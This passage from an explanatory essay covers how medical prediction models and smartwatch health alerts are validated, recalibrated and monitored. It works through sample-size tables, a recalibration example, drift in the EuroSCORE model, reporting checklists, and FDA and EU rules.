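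Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements vary and change over time. Even good results in dozens of recent, varied settings would not guarantee success in the next one. They recommend more validation studies in more places, a local test before use and monitoring afterwards. These recommendations answer the possible objection that no empirical claim can be guaranteed, and that a hospital needs to know how likely failure is, not whether it is impossible. They criticize the word "validated", which Collins and colleagues also consider misleading because readers may take it as approval for clinical use.

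In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose recurring local validation. Each hospital would test the model on its own past data, then run it in "silent mode", in which staff record its predictions but do not act on them. It would then adjust the model, put it into use and repeat the test regularly. They argue that we should not expect a model that uses information about how care works to perform equally everywhere, and they would question how a model of hospital readmissions could work as well in Mumbai as in Palo Alto.

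Their main example is a sepsis model that the health-records company Epic sold to many hospitals. According to the longer version of their argument, *All models are local* (2023), Epic reported AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83, and later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then announced that it would adapt a new version to each hospital. Lasko and colleagues give a partly different explanation for the drop, that the later researchers defined sepsis more carefully. A hospital that tested the model locally with Epic's looser definition might have seen a good result but learned little about how well the model worked for its patients.

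Local validation also requires outcome data from local patients. *Generalization in medical AI* (2023) presents it as an option for places that have both data and labels, a requirement that excludes many clinics and nearly all phone apps. Small hospitals have few cases, and a hospital that adjusts a model on its silent-mode data needs other patients to test the adjusted version. If every buyer relied on its own test, the burden of discovering that a model was bad would fall on the first hospitals to use it.

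The case for adding local tests is therefore much stronger than the case for dropping external ones. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes matching the evidence to the scope and consequences of use. A model for one hospital may need only internal, local and silent tests before a trial with patients, while a model for many hospitals also needs testing across those hospitals. By that standard, a smartwatch feature sold worldwide needs the most evidence.

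### What a sound local test needs

The participants in a validation study should be the people who will use the model, including those whose data a study would normally discard for too little wear. They should use the same device and software version as in deployment. Doctors should establish who is ill by a clinical standard, such as an interview or a blood pressure cuff. A questionnaire is a poor substitute, especially if the developers used it to label their training data. The results should include calibration and show performance separately for groups such as older people or those with darker skin.

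Validation requires enough cases. If 1% of people have a disease, a study of 5,000 will include about 50 of them. A model that flags 40 of the 50 has a sensitivity of 80%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. If a subgroup has 12 cases and the model flags 10, its true sensitivity in that subgroup could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%.

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 cases and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues consider such rules a starting point, because precision also depends on the spread of predicted risks. They ask researchers to choose how narrow the 95% confidence interval should be for the observed/expected ratio, the calibration slope, the AUROC and net benefit. Researchers then calculate how many people each measure needs and recruit the largest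 number.

The table shows their calculation for a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, 43% of whom deteriorate. The last column applies the same targets to a hypothetical disease that affects 1% of people and a model with an AUROC of 0.75. This calculation assumes that the log odds of the predicted risks roughly follow a bell curve.

| Measure | Target width of interval | COVID-19 model | Disease with 1% prevalence |
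|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 people (182 cases) | about 32,000 people (320 cases) |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 people (408 cases) | about 20,000 people (200 cases) |
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 people (149 cases) | about 9,100 people (91 cases) |

Net benefit at a 30% threshold needed 407 people, so the COVID-19 study still needs 949. For the rare disease, the target for the observed/expected ratio is stricter than necessary. With 5,000 people, a perfectly calibrated model would usually have a ratio between 0.76 and 1.32, which is an error of up to about a third of a percentage point when the average risk is 1%. Estimating the calibration slope precisely enough requires four times as many people.

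These numbers depend heavily on the researchers' choices. Narrowing the target for the slope from 0.3 to 0.2 would increase the sample needed for the COVID-19 study from 949 people to 2,137. Riley and colleagues judge the gain in precision too small to justify the larger sample, but 0.2 is the default in their software, according to R Documentation's *pmvalsampsize*. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) applied the original method to the same model with the same targets and got 1,056 people. Its own method, which allows for uncertainty about how the model will perform, gave 1,181.

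Researchers can get more cases by recruiting people at high risk, as Apple did for its hypertension study, but the correction for prevalence is then only approximate.

### Recalibration by intercept and slope

A local test may show that a model ranks people well but gives wrong risks. The hospital can then keep the model and correct its output with two numbers:

corrected log odds = a + b × predicted log odds

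The intercept a raises or lowers all predicted risks, as in the correction for prevalence. The slope b spreads them out if it is above 1 and pulls them together if it is below 1, as is typical for an overfitted model.

In an invented hospital, the Wang model performs exactly as it did on average. It predicts 340 deaths among 1,000 patients, and 221 occur. Fitting a and b to the hospital's data gives a = −0.97 and b = 0.5. A patient with a predicted risk of 90% has odds of 9 and log odds of 2.20. Multiplying 2.20 by 0.5 and subtracting 0.97 gives log odds of 0.13, or a risk of 53%. The last column shows these corrected risks, which in this example are also the true risks.

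| Predicted risk | Patients | Corrected by intercept only | Corrected by intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 4% | 11% |
| 30% | 300 | 15% | 20% |
| 60% | 200 | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 100 | 79% | 53% |
| Total deaths predicted | 340 | 221 | 221 |

Changing the intercept alone gives the right total but makes predictions worse for the lowest-risk patients. Their original predicted risk of 10% was nearly correct, and the change lowers it to 4%. Changing both the intercept and the slope corrects the predictions for every group. Neither method changes how the model ranks patients, so recalibration cannot improve a poor AUROC.

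The results across countries suggest which adjustments a new hospital could base on outside evidence and which would need local data. The Wang model's calibration slope was well below 1 throughout the expected range, so the hospital could reasonably halve the log odds before seeing any of its own outcomes. The observed/expected ratio could be far below or far above 1, so the hospital would need its own data to set the intercept.

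Recalibrating on too few cases can damage a good model. With 50 cases of the rare disease, the estimated calibration slope of a perfectly calibrated model would typically fall between 0.7 and 1.3. A hospital that recalibrated using a slope of 0.7 would distort risk estimates that were already correct.

### Monitoring after release

In 2001, the EuroSCORE model predicted that 5.6% of cardiac surgery patients would die, and 4.1% did. In a hospital with 500 operations a year, that is 28 predicted deaths and about 20 actual ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Ten years later, the same hospital would have had 38 predicted deaths and 14 actual ones, which chance cannot plausibly explain. A single hospital would therefore have noticed the problem late, although it was clear in the national data from the start. Pooling results across hospitals detects slow drift sooner but can hide a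 fault at one of them.

Monitoring the AUROC would not have helped, since it did not decline steadily. The observed/expected ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.37 and is also simpler to calculate. Checks on the readings alone, such as a change in average heart rate, can at least reveal a faulty update quickly.

Monitoring becomes harder once doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of falling ill without treatment, and the hospital treats everyone above 25%. Treatment halves the risk, so only 20 fall ill, and the model appears to predict twice as many cases as occur. If the hospital recalibrates the model on these results, the next 100 such patients will get a predicted risk of 20%, go untreated, and 40 will fall ill. The hospital can avoid this by recording who was treated and accounting for treatment, but that requires assumptions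 about how well the treatment works. *From bedside to bench* also holds that validation must be repeated as care changes, and warns that testing a tool after its release has its own difficulties.

### When the maker never learns the outcome

A watch maker usually does not find out whether a wearer had hypertension, whereas a hospital eventually learns, for most patients, whether they had sepsis. Good labels are expensive even in research, and the watch maker has no regular access to them after release.

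Feedback from wearers is a poor substitute for a validation study. Suppose 10,000 people wear a watch with the sensitivity and specificity that Apple reported, and 2,000 of them have hypertension. The watch alerts 824 people with hypertension and 616 without it, so 57% of alerts are correct. If 20% of the people with a confirmed diagnosis report the result to the maker, compared with 5% of those whose doctor found nothing, the maker hears of 165 correct alerts and 31 false ones and would conclude that 84% of alerts are correct. It would not hear about the 1,176 people with hypertension who got no alert, so it could not estimate sensitivity.

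A better method is to invite a random sample of wearers, whether or not they got an alert, and send them a blood pressure cuff. The difficulty is again the number of people needed. Suppose a feature for a disease with 1% prevalence alerts 250 of 5,000 wearers, and the maker tests all 250 and a random 1,000 of the others. It finds 30 cases among the people who got an alert and four among those who didn't. Scaled up to all 4,750 people without an alert, the four cases become 19, so the estimated sensitivity is 30 / 49, or 61%. If the random sample had contained two cases, the estimate would have been 76%, and with six cases it would have been 51%.

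Local validation needs a different meaning for watches, which are not tied to a clinical site. The nearest equivalent is to test the product in each country, age group and device version for which it is sold. People who own several generations of a watch, or who agree to share their medical records, would make this easier, but they are volunteers and may not represent other users.

### Reporting standards and what they cannot show

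Two tools help readers judge the studies behind a model. TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist. *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores* describes its 27 main items, which range from the title and methods to open science and patient involvement. PROBAST+AI assesses study quality with 34 questions, 16 on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. The questions cover the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, including whether the data were representative, whether there were enough cases and whether information could have leaked from the test data. A high risk of bias in one area makes the overall risk high.

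A paper can report all 27 checklist items for a model that does no better than chance. Incomplete reporting, however, makes studies hard to judge. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST because the review team expected ratings under the new version to mostly reflect missing information rather than demonstrated bias.

Ratings also depend on the raters. Kargarandehkordi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring*, applied the original PROBAST to 48 studies of stress, depression and anxiety.

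| Area | High risk of bias | Unclear | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Predictors | 5 | 0 | 43 |
| Outcome | 8 | 1 | 39 |
| Analysis | 12 | 1 | 35 |

Seventeen studies had a low risk of bias in all four areas, which seems generous. The reviewers count 23 studies with small samples, meaning fewer than 30 people, so at least ten of these had a low-risk rating for their analysis. Twenty of the 29 stress studies took place in laboratories. A low risk of bias in those studies means at most that they measured performance fairly in the laboratory. It does not show how well the models perform in daily life.

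Sun, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, used PROBAST+AI on similar studies of pregnant women and new mothers, and rated the analysis a serious concern in 12 of 15 assessments. None of the studies tested its model on an independent group of mothers or reported calibration. The difference between the two reviews probably comes from the tool and the raters as much as from the studies.

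A model can be rated well in the second review and still predict weakly. One of the models with no serious concerns was a regression that explained 30% of the variation in mothers' depressive symptoms. Another study reported an accuracy of 98.7% and was rated well for its outcome, although its paper named no validated scale for depression.

### What regulators require

In the United States, software that detects a disease generally needs the FDA's permission before sale. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025 on medical devices that use AI, the agency recommended that development and test data represent the intended users, and that makers report results for subgroups and plan how to monitor performance. A separate provision lets makers get permission in advance for specified changes to a device, and Apple's clearance for hypertension notifications includes a plan for such changes.

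After release, American device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their products. This system is poorly suited to finding missed cases, because a wearer who never got an alert has no reason to suspect that the watch missed something. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

The European Union's rules are more explicit. Its Medical Device Regulation requires makers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Training and test data for these systems must be sufficiently representative for their purpose and take account of the place and setting of use. The AI Act's requirements were due to apply to medical devices from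 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. However, a maker can satisfy a general duty to monitor by collecting complaints, which would not reveal the people an algorithm misses.

Products for general wellness face much lighter requirements. The European regulation does not count software for lifestyle and well-being as a medical device. The FDA does not review low-risk wellness products, and in January 2026 it extended this policy to some wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, if the maker does not offer them for diagnosing or treating disease. The maker's stated purpose therefore largely determines how much evidence it must produce. If two watches ran the same algorithm, one to warn of hypertension and the other to show a trend for personal interest, only the first would need a clinical test.
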